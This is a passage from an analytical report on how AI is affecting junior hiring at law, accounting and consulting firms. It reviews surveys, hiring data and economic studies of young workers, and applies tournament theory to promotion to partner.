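### What managers say they would do

Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 to imagine a long-term need for extra capacity. They randomly assigned 730 managers to read about standardised work, such as maintaining data or doing simple research. The other 705 read about work that required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both versions described the tasks as typical for entry-level employees. The managers then rated from one to five how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

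The average answer for standardised work was 3.21. Complexity lowered it by 0.54 points, to just below the middle of the scale. Managers wanted a person to review the AI's output for both kinds of work. They rated the importance of review at 4.32 out of five for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

Managers are more reluctant to give AI complex work, but the difference is moderate. Task complexity explains less than 4% of the variation in their answers. Managers at firms that already used more kinds of AI were more willing to use it in place of a junior, by about 0.26 points for each additional kind. The difference associated with two additional kinds was almost as large as the effect of complexity. Experience with AI may make firms more willing to trust it, or firms that trust AI may adopt more of it.

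These are stated choices about a hypothetical hire, with no wages or costs attached. Nearly half the firms were manufacturers, and the median firm had 38 employees. Unlike a manufacturer, a law firm sells its juniors' hours at a profit, which gives it an additional reason to hire them. The question also doesn't distinguish AI that replaces a junior from AI that lets a senior colleague manage without one. *Entry-level hiring since 2022 and AI's part in it* covers what firms have actually done.

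### Checking, liability and confidentiality

If an AI gets one report in five completely right, and nobody knows which one, somebody has to check all five. A good record on one kind of task doesn't remove the need to check, because models are inconsistent. Bennett and colleagues ran each task four times, and the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, got only 56.3% of the tasks right all four times.

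Juniors can do some of this checking, such as confirming that a cited case exists or that a figure matches the contract. Noticing that a memo omits the important argument takes more experience, and the strong drafts that got worse in the Minnesota trial suggest that students cannot always tell when an AI's revision is an improvement. Partners are better suited to this kind of checking, but they have little time. Suppose a partner has 30 hours a week for review, and needs one hour for an associate's report but three for an AI's. She can handle 30 reports with associates and only ten without them. A busy partner would therefore still want associates to check the AI's reports first, though she would need fewer associates than when they wrote the reports themselves.

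Liability also keeps people involved, because a lawyer has to answer for the work. Midwest Frontier AI lists several lawyers who got into trouble over their use of AI, including one in Colorado who blamed the mistakes on an intern and was suspended. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) points out that it remains unclear who is liable when an AI gives wrong advice. But a partner can take responsibility for an AI's work as easily as for an associate's, so liability is only a weak reason to keep junior lawyers.

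Confidentiality protects junior work more directly. Some clients forbid their law firms to use AI on certain matters, and somebody then has to do the routine work by hand. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a client allows AI on a matter if

*b* ≥ *ρv*

where *b* is the expected benefit, *v* is the value at stake and *ρ* is the loss the client expects from errors or leaks for each dollar at stake. The benefit is the same for every matter but the risk grows with its value, so clients forbid AI on the largest ones. These matters tend to go to the most expensive firms, where the model implies that juniors would keep more of their traditional work.

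Zhang and colleagues also compared 41 large US firms by how well associates said their firm had integrated AI. Firms in the top tier earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, and those in the bottom tier earned $1.61 million. This fits the model, but the correlation is modest and expensive firms may have other reasons to adopt AI slowly. Clients may also relax their rules on AI. According to Mercor, most leading AI companies already offer business versions that keep no client data, and more reliable models would give clients one less reason to refuse the use of AI.

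## Entry-level hiring since 2022 and AI's part in it

The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey answered a hypothetical question, and actual hiring has been more mixed. Large American law firms hired about as many new graduates in 2025 as in 2022, while the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) cut graduate hiring in Britain. Across the US economy, fewer young people now work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

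### New lawyers in the United States

SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) counts the new graduates who join the Am Law 200, the two hundred US law firms with the highest revenue. NALP, an association of legal career professionals, surveys firms about their summer programmes, in which law students work at a firm between their second and third years. Almost every student in these programmes gets an offer to return after graduating, so a firm largely decides the size of its intake when it chooses its summer class.

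| Year | New graduates hired by the Am Law 200 | Average second-year summer class per office |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,247 | |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 10 |
| 2023 | 7,640 | 10 |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 9 |
| 2025 | 7,426 | 8 |

Hiring fell by 19% between 2021 and 2022 and has barely changed since. AI cannot explain this fall, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when most of that year's new associates had already started work. SurePoint attributes the fall to unusually large classes in 2021, which firms hired after the pandemic had disrupted recruitment in 2020. Anyone who measures from 2021 may therefore wrongly blame AI for a drop of about 20%.

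NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists Despite Sharp Drop* (2026) reports that the class of 2025 found about 2,700 fewer jobs than the class of 2024, a fall of 7.7%. Law firms hired about 940 fewer graduates, and firms with more than 500 lawyers accounted for about 540 of that decline.

Most of the decline reflects a smaller graduating class. The share of graduates with a job fell only from 93.4% to 92.8%. NALP's percentages imply a class of about 35,000, so the lower employment rate explains only about 200 of the 2,700 lost jobs. The federal government also hired about 400 fewer graduates. Law firms' hiring fell by about 4.5%, while the class shrank by about 7%, so a graduate in 2025 was slightly more likely to join a law firm than one in 2024. Hiring at the largest firms fell by about 7.5%, more than at other firms but roughly in line with the size of the class.

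SurePoint found no such fall in 2025, probably because the two organisations count different things. The Am Law 200 ranks firms by revenue, so it need not match NALP's group of firms with more than 500 lawyers. NALP counts graduates who first spend a year working for a judge as court employees, but SurePoint may count them as new associates when they later join a firm. NALP warns that mergers can move firms between size groups, but mergers make firms bigger, so they should have added jobs to the top group.

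The two sources also give different numbers of graduates. SurePoint, citing the Law School Admission Council, puts the total at 42,723, up 8% on the year before. NALP's smaller figure is probably more reliable, since its records cover more than 97% of graduates from accredited schools. If SurePoint's figure is right, the largest firms hired a smaller share of graduates in 2025 than in the previous year.

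### Why hiring figures lag behind AI

The size of law firms' summer classes usually changes before hiring does. Classes averaged eight students in 2025, the lowest average since 2020, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). Those students graduated in 2026, so they aren't included in NALP's figures for the class of 2025 or SurePoint's figures for 2025. If firms run as many programmes as before, the number of new associates should fall in the autumn of 2026.

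The decline may already have stopped. During 2025, firms made 0.4% more offers for the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, and students accepted 52% of them, up three percentage points, which implies that about 6% more students accepted a place. The median office made only four offers, the lowest number on record, but averages per office are a poor guide to the total number of jobs. The median can fall while total offers hold steady if large offices make more offers or if more small offices answer the survey.

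Law firms choose most new associates about two years before they start work, so current hiring figures reflect the technology available then. In the 2023 recruiting season, when GPT-4 was a few months old, firms picked most of the associates who started in 2025. Firms have since moved recruiting earlier, making 85% of their offers before July in the 2025 season, up from 34% a year earlier. Students who received offers in early 2026 will mostly graduate in 2028. If a firm decided in 2026 to halve its intake because of AI, its numbers in NALP's figures would barely change for two years unless it also withdrew offers.

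### Trainees in Britain

British figures are also stable overall. Future solicitors usually spend two years at a firm under a training contract before they qualify. Legal Cheek, a British legal news site, compared the training contracts that 109 firms advertised in its 2026 and 2027 lists and found that the total fell 1.7%, from 2,593 to 2,549. Twenty-five firms advertised more places, 24 advertised fewer and 60 made no change. Linklaters cut its intake from 100 to 60, a loss of 40 places compared with a net fall of 44 across all the firms. Freshfields went from 85 to 70 and Kennedys from 31 to 16, while several American firms in London expanded.

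Legal Cheek attributes the largest cuts mainly to solicitor apprenticeships, six-year programmes that take people straight from school. It estimates that Linklaters will have about 40 apprentices across all six years by the time the first ones qualify. The firm has cut 40 trainees from every year's intake, and since a training contract lasts two years, it will eventually have about 80 fewer trainees at any one time. The apprentices can do only part of those trainees' work, so the firm must have had other reasons for at least some of the cut. Linklaters said only that it regularly reviews its recruitment to match its future needs.

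Legal Cheek mentions AI and Britain's weak economy as other possible influences. Firms there recruit up to two years ahead, so an intake may reflect what they expect AI to do as well as what it can already do.

### Law firms that have blamed AI

The clearest statement from a law firm comes from MinterEllison in Australia, which cut its graduate intake for 2025–26 from 104 to 72. Robbie (2026), in *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*, quotes its chief people officer, Rachel Banks, who said AI was "improving efficiency in some of the more routine work graduates traditionally start on". Her second reason was that clients increasingly want help with complex matters. The firm was not simply short of work, since client demand remained strong, according to beSpacific's *Minters breaks the big law silence*, which reprints part of the original newspaper report.

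Four other large Australian firms cut their graduate intakes in the same year: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Norton Rose Fulbright, Allens and Mallesons. All four said AI was not the main reason and pointed to seasonal variation and earlier over-hiring. LSJ's *AI to slash graduate law jobs over next decade* reports their position more strongly, as a denial that generative AI was to blame. MinterEllison competes in the same market, so over-hiring may explain part of its cut too. Firms also have reasons to shape these explanations, because naming AI suggests to clients that they are efficient, while denying its role reassures the students they want to recruit.

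Clifford Chance's job cuts in late 2025 did not involve junior lawyers, although the firm often appears in lists of law firms that have replaced juniors with AI. It told about 550 London staff in finance, human resources and technology that it would cut 50 jobs and change another 35, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) reports that the firm cited AI, changing demand and a shift of work to cheaper offices abroad. The firm's public statement mentions none of these reasons, and Szaniszlo's *Clifford Chance to cut 50 London support roles* reports that it declined to discuss AI's role with a reporter. Its trainee intake is still 100, the largest on Legal Cheek's list.

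A newer report from Israel does concern trainee lawyers. *Because of AI* (Shafir, 2026), a Hebrew-language article published in the business newspaper Globes in December 2026, reported that half of the country's large law firms were expected to cut trainee posts in the March recruiting round. The firms would cut dozens of posts between them because AI tools are changing what trainees do. If the forecast cuts go ahead, this will be the first case of many large firms in one country cutting junior posts together and naming AI as the reason.

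Legal IT Insider also cites an estimate by the research company Gartner that AI's productivity gains caused less than 1% of job losses in 2025. The estimate is weak evidence about new lawyers, because a firm can shrink its junior ranks by making fewer offers, without dismissing anyone.

### Accounting and consulting

The Big Four cut entry-level hiring earlier and more deeply than most law firms. HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring* gives figures for their British intakes from around 2023. KPMG cut its intake of graduates and school leavers from 1,399 to 942, and Deloitte went from 1,700 to 1,400. EY cut its intake by 11% to 1,600, and PwC by 6% to 1,500. Together the four firms took on about 16% fewer people.

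HRreview attributes these cuts partly to AI tools that do administrative and repetitive work. AI is doubtful as a main cause, because the firms were planning these intakes when capable models had only just appeared. Ward-Brennan (2026) offers another explanation in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream*. Consulting boomed during the pandemic, and the firms came to expect growth above 10% a year, which did not last. A firm that had recruited for such growth would need fewer graduates afterwards, even without AI.

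When PwC cut 200 graduate roles in Britain in 2025, its British head blamed poor productivity, according to *PwC slashes 200 graduate roles amid UK slowdown* (2025), which also points to slow growth across the consulting industry. PwC's global chairman, Mohamed Kande, put more weight on AI. He said the firm would miss its goal of hiring 100,000 people in five years, and that it had set the goal before AI changed its needs, Irish Legal News' *AI* reports.

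In August 2026 the head of PwC's American firm said it was hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Two months later the head of the British firm predicted that hiring of young people across professional services would "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). Both could be right, because each national firm has its own market. If hiring in Britain does recover while AI keeps improving, the slowdown in consulting was probably a more important cause of the earlier cuts there than AI.

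### Three studies of young workers

Economists have looked for AI's effect by comparing jobs, firms and industries across the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August 2026, is the best-known study. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

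Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment was therefore about 19% lower in the exposed groups than in the others, and this gap had widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

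This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures did not rise, and base pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell only where AI mostly does the task. This is their best evidence that AI is responsible, since there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office work would follow that division.

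*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) compares firms instead. It uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as having adopted AI if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

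Junior employment at adopting and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which controls for any shock that affects all staff equally, and again found a fall of about 9%. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they attributed the fall mainly to reduced hiring.

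They also found that tasks AI can perform became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but at least up to early 2025, tasks typical of senior staff had not measurably moved into those jobs. This supports the third step of the argument that automation breaks the ladder.

The third study, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses records that employers must file with the government, so its data do not depend on who uses ADP or LinkedIn. It compares industries within each state. In the 20% of these industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries.

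Tucker finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. But that rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people already employed, so if employment has shrunk, the rate can recover while firms still hire fewer people than before. Suppose an industry with 100 young workers used to hire 20 a year. If it now has 88 and hires about 18, its hiring rate is back to 20%.

### How early the decline began

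In all three studies, the decline starts suspiciously early. Tucker's figures are consistent with an immediate fall in hiring after ChatGPT's release, and the AI adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study diverge from other firms in the first quarter of 2023. AI could do little professional work then. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, barely improved the quality of law students' work in the trial by Choi and colleagues.

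Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. Recruiting and dismissing people is expensive, so a firm that expects to automate a job in two years may not want to fill it now. The researchers cannot test this directly, but companies started talking about AI more in calls with investors at the end of 2022. If expectations caused the early decline, firms that overestimated AI may start hiring juniors again.

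Something other than AI may have reduced hiring of young people from 2022, when AI also arrived. The early months of data fit both explanations. Later data are more useful because AI became far more capable in 2025 and 2026, and the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure widened over the same period. A single shock in 2022 would not obviously produce that widening.

### Other explanations for the decline

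Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much less young people's employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They tested several rival explanations for this gap by comparing occupations that are alike in some respect other than exposure.

| Occupations matched on | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
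| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make companies delay expansion, and hiring new recruits is easy to postpone. Yet comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates leaves the shortfall in entry-level hiring almost unchanged. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work.

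The other two studies also find only a limited role for interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger find no sign that juniors at adopting firms were unusually sensitive to rates. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked and came down, so they can explain only a small part of it.

**The correction after the pandemic.** Office work held up better than other work in 2020, and employers then hired heavily, so some later decline was likely even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

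A correction should have ended at that point, so it cannot easily explain the later decline. The results also barely change without technology companies, which over-hired more visibly than most. But Tucker finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and exposed occupations may have been on a different path for reasons nobody has yet measured.

Juniors learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so they may be less worth hiring at firms whose staff work remotely. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes this case and finds that the link between AI and junior hiring becomes much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. They suspect the results differ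 because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

This reply is harder for Hosseini and Lichtinger to answer. Their comparison within firms removes whatever affects juniors and seniors equally, but the argument about remote work is that it hurts juniors more. Firms that adopted remote work also seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. A firm that stopped hiring juniors because of remote work could therefore look as if it had stopped because of AI.

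**Small effects in Denmark.** *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) examined Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots and found little effect on the labor market. This is evidence that widespread use of AI need not change employment much. But the paper appeared before much of the recent progress in AI and the latest widening of the American gap. Evidence about workers who already have jobs would also miss most of the effect if firms respond mainly by hiring fewer people.

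Education is the most serious rival explanation, since matching occupations on it halves the shortfall. Occupations exposed to AI mostly employ graduates, and something other than AI may have hurt young graduates after 2022, perhaps because they learned less while universities were closed. In a second sample, which includes more firms but starts later, the shortfall drops from 19.3 points to 5.9 and is no longer statistically significant.

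Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that comparing only occupations with similar levels of education may hide some of AI's effect. A degree mostly teaches knowledge that people have written down, which is the kind language models handle best and may therefore replace. For this reason, they treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because among occupations that employ few graduates, the most exposed to AI still declined while the least exposed grew.

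The size of the effect is also uncertain because estimates differ between data sources. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. ADP's clients are larger than average, and young people may have found similar jobs at firms outside its data.

### What applies to partnerships

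None of the three studies covers partnerships separately. The closest figure is for professional, information and financial services combined, where the gap is similar in both data sources, at 23.1 points in ADP's data and 21.3 in the government survey. But this group includes software companies, banks and call centres as well as law firms, and its least exposed occupations are mostly manual, so the figure cannot show whether law firms hired fewer associates.

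The studies are poorly suited to measuring AI's effect on junior lawyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs with relatively low exposure to AI, alongside therapists and sales managers. The ratings date from the time of GPT-4 and cover all lawyers, including those who spend much of their time in court or with clients. An associate who reviews contracts all day is surely more exposed than the rating suggests. If AI has reduced hiring of associates, it would count in the study as a decline in a less exposed occupation, which would narrow the measured gap between more and less exposed jobs.

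The youngest age group also excludes most new law associates, because American lawyers go to law school after a first degree and few start work before 25. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, the shortfall in the most exposed occupations is only 4.8 points and is not statistically significant in the main sample. Accountants and consultants often start at 22, so the results for the youngest group are more relevant to them.

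Nearly all juniors in partnerships have degrees, so the most relevant comparison is between different kinds of graduate work, where AI's role is also least clear. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young people's employment has fallen overall, but by similar amounts in the occupations more and less exposed to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the decline was smaller for juniors from the most prestigious universities than for those from mid-ranked ones. Elite firms recruit heavily from the most prestigious universities, which may have protected their intakes so far.

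In Britain, accounting firms cut juniors sooner than law firms did. This fits the difference in pricing, since accounting firms on fixed fees have more to gain from automating junior work than law firms that bill by the hour. But the consulting slowdown would also have led accounting firms to cut first, and law firms had unusually strong demand in 2025 and 2026.

That demand makes the flat figures for American law firms look weaker. The Am Law 200 hired 12% more associates from other firms in 2025 than in 2024, but almost exactly the same number of new graduates. Firms may have preferred associates who were already trained, or they may have fixed their graduate intakes two years earlier and needed more people at short notice. A preference for trained associates would be an early sign of the effect predicted in the broken-ladder argument, but fixed intakes would explain the figures without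 AI.

Better evidence should come with the class of 2028, the first that firms recruited when 2026's models were available, but the size of that class will make the evidence hard to interpret. American law schools enrolled 49,783 first-year students in 2025, 11% more than the year before and the most since 2012. Even if the Am Law 200 hires as many graduates in 2028 as in 2025, a smaller share of the class will get those jobs, and many of those who don't will probably blame AI. The number of graduates hired relative to the amount of work firms have will be a better guide to AI's effect than the share of graduates who find jobs.

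## The promotion tournament with fewer contestants

An associate who joins a smaller class has fewer rivals for partnership. She might work harder because her chances are better, or relax because there is less competition. Economists study this with tournament theory, in which people compete for a fixed set of prizes awarded only by rank. In that theory, her response depends on her initial odds, how much a partnership is worth, and how closely her work reflects her effort.

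### Two contestants and one prize

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, even though her skills have not tripled. They answered that the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone who still hopes to win it.

In their model, two equally able workers compete for one promotion. Each produces

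*q* = *μ* + *ε*

where *q* is output, *μ* is effort and *ε* is luck, which averages zero. (Lazear and Rosen treat *μ* as investment in skill, but the mathematics is the same for effort.) The employer sees output and cannot tell how much of it was luck. The worker who produces more receives *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂, however narrow the margin. Effort costs a worker *C*(*μ*), and each extra unit costs more than the one before. Both workers then choose the level of effort at which

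*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

Here *C*′(*μ*) is the marginal cost of effort, or the cost of a little more effort, and *W*₁ − *W*₂ is the gap between the prizes. *g* is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Its value at zero, *g*(0), measures how likely their luck is to be almost equal. Because both work equally hard, extra effort changes the result only in those near ties, so *g*(0) is also the amount that one more unit of effort adds to a worker's chance of winning.

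Suppose that winning is worth $5 million more than losing over a career, and that working one more hour a week raises an associate's chance of winning by two percentage points. The extra hour is worth $100,000 to her, and she keeps adding hours until the next one would be worth more to her as free time.

The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. If a firm adds the same amount to both, more people will want to join, but nobody will work harder. Luck weakens the incentive. If luck follows a bell curve, doubling its standard deviation halves *g*(0). But a contest needs some luck. Without it, the smallest lead would settle the result, and Lazear and Rosen show that there may then be no stable level of effort.

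Lazear and Rosen argue that employers who can monitor effort cheaply should simply pay for effort. If employers can easily measure output, as with sales staff, they can pay for output. Tournaments suit work where it is easier to judge which of two people did better than to put a value on what either did.

### Many contestants and few prizes

Lazear and Rosen write that the essentials of their model extend to any number of contestants. In a large class, an associate's extra effort affects whether she is promoted only if she would otherwise finish very close to the cutoff. Her chance of finishing that close is small when the firm promotes one associate in twenty, greatest when it promotes about half the class, and lower again when it promotes almost everyone.

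When the odds of promotion are long, improving them greatly increases the effect of extra effort. If luck follows a bell curve, the same extra effort raises an associate's chances about 70% more when one in ten will be promoted than when one in twenty will. Improving the odds to one in five increases that effect by a further 60%. Class size matters much less. With one place for ten associates, the incentive is about 12% weaker than in a very large class with the same odds, because one rival's good luck can decide the result.

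### Why the tournament makes law firms grow

Galanter and Palay (1991), in *Tournament of Lawyers*, traced the rise of a hundred leading American firms and explained it by a "promotion-to-partner tournament". A successful partner's skills, clients and reputation bring in more work than she can do herself. She hires associates to do the rest but cannot watch them all day, so the firm promises to make the best of them partners after a set number of years. *The Elastic Tournament* (Galanter and Henderson, 2008) points out that associates can check that the firm keeps this promise by looking at what happened to earlier classes. *Up-or-out rules and the selection of partners* explains why the losers usually have to leave.

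A new partner also has more work than she can do alone, so every promotion creates a need for more associates. If a firm with 100 partners and 200 associates promotes eight associates and loses four partners in a year, it ends the year with 104 partners and needs 208 associates to keep two for each partner. It must hire sixteen associates, eight to replace those it promoted and eight to maintain the ratio, plus replacements for any who quit.

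The partnership's growth depends on three rates:

growth = promotion rate × leverage − partners' departure rate

The promotion rate is the share of associates who become partners each year. In the example, it is 4% and leverage is two associates per partner, so promotions add 8% to the number of partners each year. Because 4% of partners leave, the firm grows by 4% a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 18 years. To stop growing, it would have to promote a smaller share of its associates, employ fewer of them per partner or lose partners faster.

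Galanter and Henderson found some support for this in data on the 250 largest American firms. The average number of partners rose steadily every year from 1978, while the number of associates followed the business cycle. The 129 firms on the list in both 1979 and 2007 all increased their number of partners by at least 57%. But large firms, which had long grown by about 5% a year, grew by 8% or more after 1975, according to Burk and McGowan in *Big but Brittle*. Constant rates produce constant growth, so something besides the tournament must have changed.

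### What had changed by 2008

The classic tournament ended with promotion. Galanter and Henderson found that by 2008 the contest could last a whole career, and called this longer version the elastic tournament. Firms had begun to demote equity partners or push them out, keep some lawyers permanently on salary, and recruit partners from rivals. A much larger "mantle" of employed lawyers, including some former owners, now surrounded a core of owners.

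Equity partnership had become harder to reach. The share of the 250 largest firms with non-equity partners rose from 42.4% in 1993 to 74.8% in 2007. In the 2005 financial year the Am Law 200 added 1,455 non-equity partners but only 148 equity partners, to a total of nearly 27,000. The average wait for partnership rose from 9.13 years in 1998 to 9.65 in 2003. Galanter and Henderson also cite interviews at ten large firms in which the first question about a candidate for equity was whether she would otherwise leave and take clients with her. If so, working long hours on other people's clients may do little to help an associate become an equity partner.

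Partners were working harder too. Those 25 to 29 years out of law school billed an average of 1,538 hours in 1985 and more than 1,700 by 2003, which Galanter and Henderson attribute to fear of demotion. Associates' hours stayed at about 1,850 a year throughout. This doesn't fit tournament theory well, since both the odds of promotion and the prize had changed a good deal. The two changes may have cancelled each other out, because equity became rarer but also more lucrative. Or associates may simply have worked the hours their firms required.

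### Objections to the theory

Wilkins and Gulati objected in 1998 that the contest is neither open nor equal. Firms give some associates good work and partners' attention from early on, leave others with routine tasks, and reveal little about who is ahead. Lazear and Rosen's analysis of unequal contestants helps explain the secrecy. When one contestant has a clear lead, extra effort changes the result only if luck cancels that lead, which is less likely than a near tie between equals, so both contestants have less reason to try. A firm that hides the standings may keep more of its associates working hard. Wilkins and Gulati's objection weakens the claim that the contest is fair more than the claim that the hope of partnership motivates associates, though some associates have much less to hope for than others.

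Kordana argued in 1995 that firms hire associates to get work done, and that partners can judge this work directly without a tournament. The data on the 250 largest firms partly support him, since the number of associates rose and fell with demand, but the steady rise in partners fits Galanter and Palay's tournament theory better. A partner who reads a memo can also judge whether it is good, but not always whether the associate could have found a better argument with another day's work.

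*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) offers another explanation for the long hours. Heavy workloads help a firm find out who would make a good partner, as well as getting work done. *Monopsony and Backloaded Compensation* (Rubens and Silveira, 2026) examines whether public accounting firms pay people less than their work is worth to motivate them with higher pay later, or because the firms have power over wages. If market power explains most of the underpayment, low pay early in a career is poor evidence of a tournament.

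Burk and McGowan reject the tournament as an explanation of growth. They argue that firms grow because lawyers with complementary clients and reputations benefit from joining together. When a tax lawyer's client needs help with a merger, for example, the tax lawyer refers the client to a colleague, who later returns the favour. This explains why firms grow by recruiting established partners, which Galanter and Palay's theory leaves out. It also explains why large firms can suddenly collapse, since partners can take their clients elsewhere. Galanter and Henderson accept that many firms also opened offices in new cities to keep clients from hiring rivals.

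Burk and McGowan probably have the better account of growth, but their theory does not explain why an associate with no clients would work late. The tournament still offers a reason. In one study that Galanter and Henderson report, more interesting work, shorter hours and a larger non-equity tier each made mid-level associates at large firms more likely to want to stay for at least two more years. The larger tier presumably helped because it improved the odds of making partner. Salary and bonus made no difference. However, people can want to stay at a firm without working harder.

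### How AI could change the odds

No published model appears to cover AI's effect on a partnership's promotion tournament. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models AI's effect on career ladders but leaves out promotion incentives. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) leaves contests in which AI replaces or assists effort to future research. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the older theory.

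The right-hand side of Lazear and Rosen's formula is the value to a junior of a little more effort. The table shows how each of five changes would affect that value on its own, in a large class where luck follows a bell curve. How much harder juniors then work depends on how quickly extra effort becomes tiring.

| Change | Value of extra effort |
|---|---|
| Odds of promotion rise from 10% to 20% | Up 60% |
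| Odds of promotion rise from 50% to 80% | Down 30% |
| Gap between the prizes shrinks by 30% | Down 30% |
| A junior's effort affects her output half as much | Down 50% |
| Luck varies half as much | Up 100% |

LawFuel estimates that a new associate at a top firm has roughly a one in twenty chance of becoming an equity partner there, though it gives no source for the figure. If the odds are anywhere near that, having fewer rivals for the same number of places should make associates work harder.

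But the number of places may fall too. Suppose AI lets the firm with 100 partners cut its associates from 200 to 120. If it still promotes eight a year, the share of associates promoted each year rises from 4% to 6.7%. If it keeps the share at 4%, it promotes about five a year and the partnership almost stops growing. If the partners decide not to grow the partnership, they promote only four, or 3.3%, so each associate has a worse chance than before despite having fewer rivals. Maister's argument that lower leverage improves the odds assumes that the firm keeps growing at the same rate.

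Partners may well prefer not to increase their number, since each new equity partner takes a share of the profits, and in 2025 the largest firms added equity partners more slowly than other lawyers. Juniors also compete for partnership with people who join later. Shuchman reports in *Big Law May Be Training AI Better Than Its Associates* that the Am Law 200 hired more lateral lawyers than new graduates in 2025, for the third time in five years. By hiring laterally, a firm can cut its graduate intake and still have as many candidates for partnership.

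A smaller intake could also affect how juniors see themselves. In the model from *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), people who make a shorter shortlist consider themselves stronger relative to the field and expect to finish higher. Recruits to a small, selective class might react the same way, at least until they met the other recruits.

### How AI could change the prize

The prize is the gap between what a partner earns and what she would have earned without the promotion, so it falls by a larger percentage than partners' income does. Suppose a partner earns $3 million a year and an associate who misses out earns $1 million elsewhere, a gap of $2 million. If automation cuts the partner's income by 20% because clients no longer pay for junior hours, she earns $2.4 million and the gap shrinks by 30%. That would cancel most of the benefit of an improvement in the odds of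 promotion from 10% to 15%.

If clients keep paying close to the old price, the gap widens instead. It has probably widened so far, since partners' profits rose strongly in 2025. Associates at those firms now have a small chance of winning a growing prize, much as they did before AI.

The losers' pay matters as much as the winners'. Standard models assume that a firm can set both, but *Promotion Tournaments in Market Equilibrium* (Zábojník, 2008) points out that rival employers limit this freedom, because people who are unhappy with their pay can leave. If AI makes experienced lawyers more productive, companies may pay more for associates who missed partnership, which would make losing less painful. If AI replaces those lawyers too, the gap between winners' and losers' pay widens and the contest becomes harsher. The non-equity tier also makes losing less painful and gives the associates who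 end up there a second contest to enter.

Attracting juniors and motivating them are different problems. Galanter and Henderson note that a 40% chance of earning $500,000 a year is worth the same, to someone indifferent to risk, as a 10% chance of earning $2 million. A less prestigious firm can therefore compete for recruits by offering better odds. But extra effort is worth about 45% less to juniors at the firm with the better odds, assuming a large tournament, luck that follows a bell curve, and the same pay for losers at both firms. If AI leaves a firm with fewer juniors and smaller profits, the firm could stay just as attractive to graduates but get less effort from them.

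### How AI could hide effort

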